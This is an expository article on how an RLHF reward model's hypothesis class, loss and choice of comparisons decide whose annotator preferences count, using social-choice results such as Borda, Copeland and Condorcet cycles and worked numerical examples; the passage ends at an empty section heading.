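# How a reward model's hypothesis class decides whose preferences count

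## How one score is learned from many people's choices

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how much people would like the response. Developers of language models use it in place of human judgment because nobody can write down a formula for a tactful or useful answer, and paying people to grade every answer a model produces during training would cost too much. But most people can look at two answers and pick the better one. So developers collect a limited number of these picks, fit the reward model to them, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

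The people who choose between responses (annotators) disagree, often for good reasons, but the reward model gives each response a single score. Whose preferences that score reflects depends on who the annotators are, how many hold each view, and the model's hypothesis class, which is the set of scoring functions that its architecture, features and constraints allow it to represent.

### From comparisons to a trained model

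InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, is the standard example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained it. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers that were used to fine-tune GPT-3. The contractors then ranked batches of four to nine responses to the same prompt, and each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. Those who supplied the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The researchers fitted a reward model to the comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model.

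The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) uses no reward model because a program can check the answer to every one of its reinforcement learning prompts. Open-ended writing and advice can't be checked this way, so training for them still uses reward models, sometimes ones built by other projects. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, collected no new human labels and took its scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an existing open reward model. Every project that reuses such a model also inherits its treatment of minority preferences.

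### The Bradley-Terry loss

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for a response and $r(x,y)$ for the score. The usual way to connect scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. The derivation in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts by giving each item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and setting the chance that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r_i}$ and dividing through turns this into

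$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance either way. A lead of 1 means about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. To fit the scores, developers take $N$ recorded choices, each with a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, and minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

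For each recorded choice, the loss function subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen one's and converts the difference into the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. It then takes minus the logarithm of that probability and averages over all choices. The loss for one choice is $\log 2$, about 0.69, if the two scores are equal. It falls to about 0.13 if the chosen response leads by 2, and rises to about 2.13 if it trails by 2, because the model then confidently predicted the wrong choice.

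The formula uses only differences in score, so adding the same constant to every score has no effect. If a share $p$ of annotators choose $y$ over $y'$, and the model can set the gap between the two scores freely, the loss is smallest at a gap of $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. That is about 0.41 for a 60% majority and 2.2 for a 90% one. The gap depends on how the votes split, not on how much the annotators cared, so a 60% majority produces a gap of 0.41 whether its preference is faint or strong.

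### The parts of a hypothesis class

Most reward models have the form

$$r(x,y) = g\big(\varphi(x,y)\big).$$

Here a pretrained language model (the base model) turns the prompt and response into a vector of features $\varphi$, called the representation, and the reward head $g$ turns that vector into a score. In *CRISP* (2026), a project on cultural propriety, the base model is a version of Qwen3 and the head is linear, with $r = w^\top h + b$, where $h$ is the vector the base model computes at the last token of the text. The head starts from random weights, and training adjusts both the head and the base model.

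The reward model in *OR Else* (2026) uses the same loss but has a different hypothesis class. Its base model is a frozen Llama-3.2-1B, and training changes only the head, a small network with one hidden layer and about a million parameters. The head therefore can't learn any distinction that is missing from the vector the base model produces. Training in *CRISP* can change the corresponding vector, but it starts from Qwen's pretrained weights and makes small updates over two passes through the data.

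| Part | Typical options | What is settled before the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A pretrained language model of some size and family | Everything, including its starting weights |
| Representation | Frozen, or fine-tuned along with the head | Whether it can change, and where it starts |
| Reward head | Linear, or a small network | Its shape, but not its weights |
| Output type | One number for everybody, or one per user | Everything |
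| Regularization | Penalties on large weights, dropout, few passes through the data | The kind, and usually the strength |

In the usual workflow, the preference data directly adjust only the model's numerical weights. Developers may try several other design settings and keep those with the best held-out accuracy (the share of unseen comparisons that the model predicts correctly). The data then influence these settings too, but only through an average. Developers often choose the settings for reasons unrelated to anyone's preferences. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters because it saved computing power and because training at 175 billion could be unstable.

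The output type is the part of the hypothesis class that most directly concerns disagreement between people. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) model each person $i$ as having a private weight vector $\theta_i$ over shared features, so that person's reward for a text with features $a$ is the inner product $\langle \theta_i, a\rangle$. A standard reward model has only one such vector to represent everyone.

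Regularization is any penalty or constraint that favours some functions in the class over others. A hard cap on the size of the weights removes functions from the class, whereas a penalty keeps them in but adds to their loss. The default settings in Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, the documentation of a widely used training library, switch off weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout and a term that centres the scores on zero. Some regularization remains, because stopping after one pass through the data, which is common practice, keeps the weights close to where they started. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) also relays an observation by Hollender and Kraiczy that Bradley-Terry training implicitly limits the size of the weights. Wherever some annotators contradict the score, scaling up every weight greatly increases the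 loss on their comparisons.

### Why fitting one score is a kind of vote

Annotators can disagree because some of them make mistakes about a question that has a right answer, such as which of two summaries leaves out a key fact. Pooling many judgments then cancels errors. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) accept maximum likelihood fitting as a sensible tool for that case, but they object to using it when people disagree because their values or priorities differ. The minority's choices are then not errors, but the loss handles them exactly as it would handle errors, and the code and data look the same in both cases.

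Once people differ in this way, fitting the score applies an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one collective ranking. There are many such rules. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known voting rules, applied to the same ballots, each put a different option first. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), developers determine the rule through how they sample comparisons, which model of choice they assume and which loss they minimize, rather than choosing it directly. The hypothesis class also affects the rule. Methods that skip the separate reward model, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), also aggregate preferences, because they fit the same kind of score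 implicitly.

Pooling also destroys information. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that the pooled preference is 50% both when everyone is indifferent between two responses and when the population is split evenly into two strongly opposed camps. A more general result by Qin and colleagues, restated in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), is that anonymous pairwise choices are not enough to identify the mix of preferences behind them. It helps if the developer knows which choices came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues survey work in which, under some structural assumptions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the distribution of annotator types.

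Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, supplies some minimum requirements for judging the outcome. Suppose three people rank responses A, B and C:

- Mira: A, then B, then C
- Jonas: B, then A, then C
- Tess: A, then C, then B

All three prefer A to C, so unanimity (also called Pareto optimality) requires the reward model to score A above C. Every standard voting rule meets this very weak requirement, but a linear reward model can violate it. Pairwise majority consistency is a stronger requirement. If a ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the model must return that ranking. Here the ranking is A, B, C, because Mira and Tess outvote Jonas on A against B, Mira and Jonas outvote Tess on B against C, and all three prefer A to C.

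If Jonas and Tess each swap A and C in their lists, Jonas has B, C, A and Tess has C, A, B. Majorities still prefer A to B and B to C, but Jonas and Tess now form a majority for C over A. This is a Condorcet cycle, in which the group's preferences form a loop even though each person's are consistent. It is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the paradox in 1785. Scores put the options in a single order, so any ranking by score overrules two of the three people on at least one pair. Pairwise majority consistency therefore places no requirement on the ranking in this case.

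Ge and colleagues apply the majority requirement only if some function in the hypothesis class can produce the majority's ranking. A reward model too crude to represent what most people want therefore meets the requirement by default. Nasipuri and colleagues drop this exemption and instead measure how far the score would have to depart from the class to comply.

### Three ways for a group to lose

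Suppose 100 annotators judge replies to people who asked for comments on a draft. Sixty of them, the direct group, prefer replies that state a fault directly. The other forty, the polite group, want the same fault stated courteously. The polite group can lose in three different ways.

A group's preference may be inexpressible, meaning that no function in the hypothesis class reproduces it, whatever the data. Suppose the developers freeze a base model that maps the blunt and courteous versions of a criticism to the same vector, then train a reward head on top of it. Every possible reward head gives both versions the same score, even if all 100 annotators prefer the courteous one.

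A reward model can be unable to express a preference even when the responses have different representations. Nasipuri and colleagues place three responses on a line, at 0, 1 and 2. A linear score can only rise or fall along the line, so it can produce only two of the six possible rankings. If the line measures directness, a linear score can't represent the preferences of someone who likes a moderately direct reply best.

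A preference may also be outvoted even though the reward model can express it. Suppose the representation separates the blunt version from the polite one, and all 100 annotators judge the pair. If 60 choose the blunt version, the loss is smallest when that version scores about 0.41 higher, so the polite group loses because it is the minority.

Changing the mix of annotators or learning a separate score for each user would help here, but using a bigger base model would not. Whether anything needs fixing depends on one's values. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that following the average labeler may be undesirable. They suggested that when text disproportionately affects a minority group, the preferences of labelers from that group might deserve more weight.

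Finally, the model may be able to express a preference, even a popular one, but the loss or the penalty may give it too little weight. Suppose 70 of the 100 annotators prefer the polite version of condolence letters, but politeness shifts its feature in the representation by only a tenth as much as directness shifts its own. Politeness then needs a weight ten times as large to produce the same difference in score. A penalty on squared weights is a hundred times as large for that weight, so the fitted difference is smaller than the 70–30 split implies.

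If the courteous letter is also less direct, that shortfall can reverse the order. The loss can have a similar effect even without an explicit penalty. Halpern and colleagues explain that because all comparisons share the same weights, the fit favours differences that appear in many comparisons or change the features a lot, at the expense of other differences. A reasonable baseline for judging the shortfall is the set of scores the same data would produce if each response's score could be set independently. The ranking would then follow the Borda rule, which orders options by their average share of wins against the others.

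### Why nobody notices

None of these losses is visible in an ordinary training run. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists metrics for reward training that include the average training loss and the overall proportion of correct predictions, but none that are broken down by group.

An average like that can favour the lopsided model. Suppose the direct and polite groups agree on 70% of pairs and disagree on the other 30%. A model that gets every agreed pair right and sides with the direct group on every contested one is 100% accurate for the direct group and 70% accurate for the polite group, which averages to 88%. A model that also gets every agreed pair right but divides the contested pairs evenly between the groups is 85% accurate, so a developer who selects on accuracy rejects the even-handed model.

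OpenAI's researchers tested whether their reward model carried over to new people by splitting their labelers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% on the training labelers to 69.6% on the held-out ones. This is decent evidence that the model carries over to new labelers of the same sort, but weak evidence about any group with distinctive tastes, since an average over five held-out groups can be high even if accuracy is poor for one kind of person. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) is less reassuring, finding that six top-ranked reward models match human ratings less closely on examples where annotators disagree.

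The results often can't be broken down afterwards by who made the choices. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons had a single labeler because of cost, so nobody could see where a second person would have chosen differently. Hugging Face instructs users to supply a dataset with only two columns, "chosen" and "rejected", which leaves no field for who chose.

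## What a reward model does when every response has its own score

The least restricted reward model would be a lookup table with one entry per response, where training could set each entry to any number without changing the others. Nobody would deploy one, because it has no score for responses missing from its training data. It is still a useful baseline because it can express every possible ranking. If someone's preference loses, the cause must be the training loss, the mix of annotators, the choice of which responses to compare, or the decision to use the same scores for everybody, rather than the features or the architecture. In real models, preferences can also lose because the scores share parameters.

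### Why the fit ranks responses by win rate

Take a single prompt, and suppose that for each comparison the developer draws both responses independently from the same distribution $D$. Suppose also that there are enough comparisons to reveal $P(y \succ z)$, the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$, for every pair. The Borda score of a response is its chance of beating a randomly drawn opponent,

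$$B(y) = \sum_z D(z)\,P(y \succ z),$$

where a response drawn against itself counts as half a win. The Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over all comparisons, is

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{y,z} D(y)\,D(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big).$$

Halpern and colleagues prove in a few lines that the scores minimizing this loss put the responses in order of $B$. Nudge the score of one response $y$ and hold the others fixed. The loss then changes at the rate

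$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r(y)} = D(y)\sum_z D(z)\Big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) - P(y \succ z)\Big].$$

The bracket is the win share that the model predicts for $y$ against $z$, minus the real one. At the minimum this derivative is zero for every response, so the fitted scores $r^*$ satisfy

$$\sum_z D(z)\,\sigma\big(r^*(y)-r^*(z)\big) = B(y).$$

The fitted model gets each response's overall win rate exactly right, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. Let $f(t) = \sum_z D(z)\,\sigma(t - r^*(z))$ be the win rate the model predicts for a response with score $t$. Every term in the sum rises with $t$, so $f$ does too. The same $f$ applies to every response because all responses are compared with the same pool. Since $B(y) = f(r^*(y))$, one response has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher fitted score.

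If a response wins all its comparisons, the loss keeps falling as its score grows, so the loss has no minimum. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) fixes this by adding a small penalty on squared scores. With this penalty, responses are still ranked by Borda score when all pairs are equally common.

The win-rate identity is much older than reward models. Halpern and colleagues trace it to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 and Ford in 1957, and Daniels and Jech later restated it. All of them assumed that the Bradley-Terry model had generated the results. *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) came closest to the modern statement, which doesn't need that assumption. Siththaranjan and colleagues then restated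 the identity for RLHF.

In a small test, the responses were numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, every annotator's utility equalled the number. From 0.8 upwards, half the annotators got twice the number and the other half got nothing, so the average utility still equalled the number. A response at 0.9 therefore has a higher average utility than one at 0.5, but its Borda score is lower (0.50 against 0.60) because half the annotators find it worthless. An ordinary reward model learned scores that followed the Borda scores closely and departed from the average utilities.

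### Five people and three colours

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which this rule overrides a majority. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. Three people rank blue first, then red, then green. Red beats green in all five rankings and blue in two, for 7 wins. Blue beats red and green in three rankings each, for 6 wins, and green beats only blue, in two rankings, for 2 wins.

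| Colour | People who rank it first | Wins in individual rankings | Colours it beats by majority | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 7 | 1 | 1.55 |
| Blue | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1.24 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

So red comes first, although three of the five people put blue first. The last column gives the Bradley-Terry scores for these votes, with green set to 0. From those scores the model predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but only 40% do. It predicts 82% for red over green (actually 100%) and 78% for blue over green (actually 60%). All three predictions are wrong, but together they give each colour the correct overall win rate, as the derivation requires.

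If the annotators had compared only red with blue, blue would lead by 0.41. Everyone prefers red to green, but including green in the comparisons puts red first. The Borda rule violates what social choice theorists call independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement that adding an option never change the order of the others.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues think a language model should answer blue here. They propose replacing the score with a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average in head-to-head votes. For these five people, the maximal lottery puts all its probability on blue.

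### Who gains and who loses

Red isn't obviously the wrong answer, though, since nobody ranks it last and two people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as a rule that favors broadly acceptable responses, ranking compromises higher and polarizing responses lower. Critics answer that it gives bland options a systematic advantage over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Blandness may be worth accepting in a chatbot that everyone has to share.

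*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) predicts that RLHF will both dissatisfy majorities and erase minorities. These predictions are compatible because the outcome depends on how many responses are being compared. With only two, the Borda score is the vote share, so the majority wins. A majority can lose its favourite only when there are three or more, as in the colour example. *Differential Voting* (2026) makes the same distinction for the logistic loss, which follows the majority on any single pair and becomes Borda-like only when it sums over many pairs.

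Siththaranjan and colleagues use the example of a college admissions chatbot to show how a minority can lose out. Most of the chatbot's users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. They vote against responses that mention it, and the chatbot learns to leave it out. The majority avoids a small annoyance, but poorer students miss information that could decide whether they can afford college.

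When responses are equally common in the comparisons, each annotator adds to a response's Borda score the share of other responses they would rank below it, no matter how strong their preferences are. Borda count therefore gives less weight to people with extreme likes or dislikes than average utility does. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can also be a safeguard, since a system that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

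The fit provably recovers the ranking by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response. The Pell Grant case doesn't meet this condition because people disagree mostly about one kind of response.

Even when majority votes and average values give the same order, a reward model can rank the responses differently. Suppose that in the colour example the three people who like blue value it at 10, red at 1 and green at 0, while the other two value red at 2, green at 1 and blue at 0. The averages are 6 for blue, 1.4 for red and 0.4 for green. Every majority vote matches that order, but the fitted reward model still puts red first.

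Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences under this rule. If the three who prefer blue claim to like green better than red, the count becomes 6 for blue, 5 for green and 4 for red, so blue wins. Blue would also win if only two of them did this. Misreporting this way takes coordination and some knowledge of how the developer will use the labels, so it is probably a bigger worry for public feedback than for a small team of contractors.

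### The choice of comparisons

The distribution $D$ appears in the definition of the Borda score, so the ranking depends on which responses the developer puts in front of annotators. In the colour example, let $g$ be the share of green among the sampled responses. Subtracting blue's Borda score from red's leaves

$$B(\text{red}) - B(\text{blue}) = 0.5\,g - 0.1.$$

Red therefore wins if green makes up more than a fifth of the sample, and blue wins if green makes up less. The result can flip even if every annotator's preferences stay the same. In practice, a language model usually generates the candidates, so how often it produces each response determines $g$ before any annotator sees a comparison.

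*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that ideal training multiplies the base model's probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's score. Stronger optimization can therefore make the model choose red almost every time, even though red's score is only 0.31 higher.

The sample often becomes lopsided because of near-duplicates. A language model tends to produce the same few answers in many wordings, and the number of wordings of each answer in the data has little to do with what people want. Suppose the candidates include three extra shades of blue that everyone treats as interchangeable with the original. Green falls from a third of the responses to a sixth, which is below the threshold, and blue wins. Someone who wanted red to win could add shades of green instead.

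*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) studies this kind of manipulation in public rankings of language models, which also use Bradley-Terry scores. A developer can raise a model's rank by strategically choosing which other models to enter. The paper tests a variant that gives $1/r$ points to the model at rank $r$, so top places count for much more than lower ones. The variant also changes rankings that nobody has manipulated, and the version closest to the classical rule needs groups of voters large enough to have compared every model.

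In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) formalize the problem as a requirement that adding a response very close to an existing one should give the two nearly equal scores and barely change the scores of existing responses. They prove that the standard fit with a penalty on squared scores fails this requirement, and propose a reweighted loss that meets it. Each response's weight is the probability that it is the nearest response in the data to a point picked at random from the space of possible responses. The new loss multiplies the term for each pair by the weights of both responses, and weights the penalty in the same way.

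In their illustration, the space is a square with sides of length 1, and the data hold responses at three corners, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the (1,1) response at (0.9,1) cuts the original's weight to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395. Their combined weight is 0.42, only a little more than the original had alone, and the other two weights drop slightly to 0.34 and 0.24. The fitted scores then follow each response's weighted win rate, so extra copies add little.

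Procaccia and colleagues tried both methods on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o-mini generated the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who weighted food, art and romance differently. With the standard loss, romance had the highest average score in the original data, but art overtook it once the researchers added near-duplicates. With the reweighted loss, the averages hardly changed. This is a constructed case, and the researchers don't use it to estimate how common the problem is. Their theory also assumes many comparisons for every pair, whereas a typical generated response appears in just one. They suggest grouping similar responses into clusters first.

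A deeper limitation is that the weights depend on an embedding, a measure of distance and a choice of what counts as the whole space. Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only relative to these. The proof also assumes that every annotator's utility changes little between nearby responses. If the embedding places a blunt criticism and a courteous one very close together, that assumption fails for anyone who cares about courtesy, and the method treats the two as copies. Whoever picks the embedding therefore decides which differences between responses are large enough to matter.

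### Taking the majority vote first

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects have collected several labels for each pair and trained only on the majority's choice, treating the size of the majority as noise. This changes the voting rule, although it looks like routine data cleaning.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that the fit then follows Copeland's rule, which ranks each response by how many others it beats in a majority vote. This follows from the derivation above, because replacing each share $P(y \succ z)$ with 1 if most annotators prefer $y$ and with 0 if most prefer $z$ turns a response's total wins into its number of majority victories. In the colour example, blue beats both rivals and red beats only green, so blue comes first.

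When the set of comparisons is complete and each response has its own score, this rule satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. If one response beats each of the others in a majority vote, making it the Condorcet winner, the rule also ranks it first.

Under majority voting, a 51% majority and a unanimous one produce the same label, so a group outvoted 51% to 49% on every pair has no effect on the training labels. Xiao and colleagues consider two responses where three people prefer one and two prefer the other. The standard fit to all five votes puts the two rewards 0.41 apart, and a language model that produced responses in proportion to $e^{r}$ would give the minority's choice 40% of the time. With a majority-voted label, only regularization stops the gap from growing without limit, and the language model would almost never give the minority's choice.

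Xiao and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF data often have the same all-or-nothing form, because most pairs have a single labeler. They prove that the standard fit then satisfies pairwise majority consistency and finds the Condorcet winner if one exists. They suggest this explains why RLHF works so well.

The explanation is weaker than it sounds, because the "majority" on each pair is one person. Suppose a developer asks one of the five people, drawn at random, about each pair of colours. Blue wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time, red wins both of its 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle in the remaining 24%. The theorem guarantees that the fit follows the labels the developer happened to record, but those may differ from what most people want. Xiao and colleagues themselves call the good behaviour largely incidental and a result of cost constraints.

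They also propose a stronger standard, group preference matching, which requires a model's answers to reflect each subgroup in proportion to its size. For the five people, that means red 40% of the time, blue 60% and green never. A model that produces colours in proportion to $e^{r}$, with the standard scores as $r$, gives about 51% red, 38% blue and 11% green. Training on majority-voted labels doesn't meet the standard either, because it pushes the model towards blue alone.

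### One logistic curve for everybody

The lookup table can hold any scores, but a single logistic curve still has to turn the differences between them into choice probabilities. Even if each annotator chooses according to a logistic curve of their own utilities, averaging those curves doesn't generally give the logistic curve of the average utility, so the pooled data no longer fit the model that fits each annotator.

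*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows the effect with two types of user, who choose between a new option and a default worth 0 to everyone. The new option is worth 1 to 70% of users and $-M$ to the other 30%. With $M = 10$, its average utility is $-2.3$. The first group picks it 73% of the time and the second almost never does, so users choose it in about $0.7 \times 0.73 = 0.51$ of comparisons. Because that is just over half, its fitted score is slightly positive. Raising $M$ to a hundred or a million barely changes the data, so the model still recommends the new option however much it harms the 30%.

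Procaccia and colleagues prove that with just two annotators and two responses, no method can reliably recover the average utility from the pooled shares, even with unlimited data. Suppose 60% of the pooled comparisons favor one response. Both annotators might have a utility gap of 0.41, making the average gap 0.41. Or one might have a gap of 10 and the other a gap of about $-1.39$, which gives the same 60% but an average gap of 4.3.

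Halpern and colleagues cite bounds by Gölz and colleagues on how much average utility can be lost. Utilities are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\eta$ measures how sharply people's choices respond to them. For large $\eta$, the best available average utility is, in the worst case, at least about $\eta$ times what people get from always receiving the Borda winner. A maximal lottery limits this factor to about $\eta/2$, and no rule that uses one anonymous comparison per annotator can guarantee a smaller factor.

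For utilities that are linear in a set of features, Aouad and colleagues work out whose preferences the fit discounts. Let $\beta$ be a user's weight vector and $X$ the difference in features between two responses. If $X$ follows a normal distribution centred on zero, the fitted vector points in the direction of

$$\mathbb{E}_\beta\big[w(\beta)\,\beta\big], \qquad w(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\sigma'(X^\top\beta)\big].$$

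Since $\sigma' = \sigma(1-\sigma)$, the weight $w(\beta)$ is the average variance of that user's choices. The variance is 0.25 on a pair where the user is undecided and 0.0475, about a fifth as much, where the user is 95% sure. As $\beta$ grows, $w(\beta)$ shrinks in inverse proportion, so the product $\beta w(\beta)$ levels off above zero. Very confident users therefore keep the influence of one firm vote each, but lose the extra influence that an average of utilities would give them for having more at stake. Aouad and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the most confident users are ignored in the limit.

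As a remedy, Aouad and colleagues propose the sign estimator, which assumes that people's deviations from the average utility are symmetric. Under this assumption, the majority on every pair prefers the response with the higher average utility. So instead of fitting probabilities, they look for scores that agree with as many recorded choices as possible. An exact search is computationally intractable in general, so they use a smooth approximation and sharpen it during training.

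They tested it on 200 simulated people, chosen from a collection of more than 2,500 "digital twins", each built from a real person's answers to about 500 questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each twin was to prefer one answer over the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers then fitted a linear utility to each twin, using 2,880 features from the open model gpt-oss-20b, and treated the average of the 200 utilities as the truth.

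With 200,000 simulated comparisons, the standard fit was 63° from the true average direction and the sign estimator was 41° from it, where 0° is a perfect match and 90° is unrelated. The sign estimator also reduced the share of pairs on which the fitted model disagreed with the true average, from 12% or 13% to about 8%. It beat a method that sorts users into two, three or five groups and fits a reward model to each, even though that method uses information about which comparisons came from the same user.

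Changing only the loss produced this sizeable improvement, even though the twins' utilities did not satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly. But both the annotators and the true average came from language models, so it is uncertain how large the gain would be among real people. Symmetry also fails when a minority has the most to lose. In the example with the 70% and 30%, a slim majority of choices favours the new option, and the sign estimator selects it too.

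## A linear score on fixed features can overrule a unanimous choice

A lookup table can't reverse a unanimous preference. If everyone prefers response A to response B, then anyone who ranks B above a third response also ranks A above it, so A has the higher win rate. This guarantee can fail when the score is computed from features, even if the features can express what everyone agrees on.

Ge and colleagues proved this in a model they call linear social choice. Each of the $m$ responses $c$ has a known vector $x_c$ of $d$ features. These features are fixed, as when a developer trains a linear head on a frozen base model. A weight vector $\theta$ gives response $c$ the score $r_\theta(c) = \langle \theta, x_c\rangle$. Each annotator has a private weight vector and ranks all the responses by the scores it gives. The developer sees only the rankings and has to return one weight vector for everybody.

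The model makes the generous assumption that every annotator's ranking is itself linear. A linear score can therefore express any one annotator's preferences, so any failure comes from combining them.

### What a linear score cannot rank

With a single feature, as in the example of the moderately direct reply, a linear score can produce only two of the six rankings of three responses. With more features, each pair of responses defines a boundary in the space of weight vectors, with the first response scoring higher on one side and the second on the other. Together, these boundaries divide the space into regions. Each region contains all the weight vectors that give one particular ranking, so there are as many expressible (or "feasible") rankings as regions.

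Ten responses with two features each form 45 pairs. Each pair gives at most one boundary line through the origin in the plane of possible weights, and these lines cut the plane into at most 90 sectors. A linear score can therefore produce at most 90 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings. In general, a linear score on $d$ features can rank $m$ responses in at most $m^{O(d)}$ ways, where the exponent grows at most linearly with $d$. For fixed $d$, the total number of rankings, $m!$, grows faster than any such power of $m$.

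Nasipuri and colleagues show that a linear score on $d$ features can produce any ranking of up to $d+1$ responses, provided their features have no special alignment, such as three points on a line. This limit rarely matters for a single prompt, since InstructGPT's contractors ranked at most nine responses at a time, while a language model's representation has hundreds or thousands of features. It becomes a constraint with many prompts because the same weights must score the responses to all of them. The test of the sign estimator, for example, used 43,834 pairs of answers but only 2,880 features, so a linear score could match only a tiny share of the possible patterns of choices.

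Compromise responses are especially easy for a linear score to overrule. In an example by Ge and colleagues, six responses lie in opposite pairs on three feature axes, each at distance 1 from the origin, and a seventh lies at (1/4, 1/4, 1/4). Three annotators each have a different favourite among the six, and all rank the seventh second, so it beats every other response in a majority vote. A lookup table would also rank it first, since it wins 15 of its 18 individual comparisons and the runner-up wins 14.

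A linear score is always highest at an outer corner of the set of responses, so it cannot rank a response inside the set first. Ge and colleagues waive the majority requirement in such cases. Three annotators can therefore share a second choice that beats every other response in a majority vote, and the reward model must still rank something else first, even though a linear score could reproduce each annotator's own ranking.

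### A unanimous choice reversed

Unanimity can fail even when a linear score could satisfy it. This example adapts the one in Ge and colleagues' proof, adding labels for the features. Suppose the features are an answer's length and accuracy, and three answers have the features $A = (2,1)$, $B = (1,1)$ and $C = (0,0)$. Two thirds of the annotators are thorough readers who value length and accuracy equally, so their weights are $(1,1)$ and they rank the answers A, B, C. The other third are hurried readers who just want short answers, so their weights are $(-1,0)$ and they rank the answers C, B, A.

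With weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the fitted score puts A ahead of B by $\theta_1$, B ahead of C by $\theta_1+\theta_2$, and A ahead of C by $2\theta_1+\theta_2$. Two weights are enough to give three answers any gaps at all, so the win-rate rule for lookup tables still applies. The model has to predict that A wins two thirds of its comparisons and that C loses two thirds of its own:

$$\sigma(\theta_1) + \sigma(2\theta_1+\theta_2) = \tfrac{4}{3}, \qquad \sigma(\theta_1+\theta_2) + \sigma(2\theta_1+\theta_2) = \tfrac{4}{3}.$$

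Subtracting one equation from the other gives $\theta_2 = 0$, so accuracy gets no weight, although two thirds of the annotators care about it as much as length. The remaining equation, $\sigma(\theta_1)+\sigma(2\theta_1) = 4/3$, holds at $\theta_1 \approx 0.468$, where the two terms are 0.615 and 0.718. Accuracy drops out because the votes split two to one on every pair, which makes the best-fitting scores evenly spaced, and length alone can produce that spacing.

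We now add a near-copy of each answer. The copies of A and B are shorter by a small amount $\varepsilon$, and the copy of C is at $(-\varepsilon, 2\varepsilon)$, so it is slightly shorter and slightly more accurate than C. Everybody prefers this copy to C, because thorough readers lose $\varepsilon$ on length but gain $2\varepsilon$ on accuracy, and hurried readers gain $\varepsilon$ from the shorter text.

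As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the fitted weights approach the same $(0.468, 0)$, because each original comparison appears four times and the comparisons between an answer and its own copy add a nearly constant amount to the loss. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the weights are about $(0.456, 0.024)$.

| Answer | Length, accuracy | Value to thorough readers | Value to hurried readers | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
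| A | 2, 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.936 |
| Copy of A | 1.99, 1 | 2.99 | −1.99 | 0.931 |
| B | 1, 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.480 |
| Copy of B | 0.99, 1 | 1.99 | −0.99 | 0.475 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of C | −0.01, 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.004 |

The model scores the copy of C below C, although every annotator prefers the copy. The same features could produce the opposite result, since the thorough readers' weights would rank the copy above C and put all six answers in the order that most people want. The model therefore also violates pairwise majority consistency. More data wouldn't help, because the calculation already uses everyone's complete ranking.

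### Why shared weights cause this

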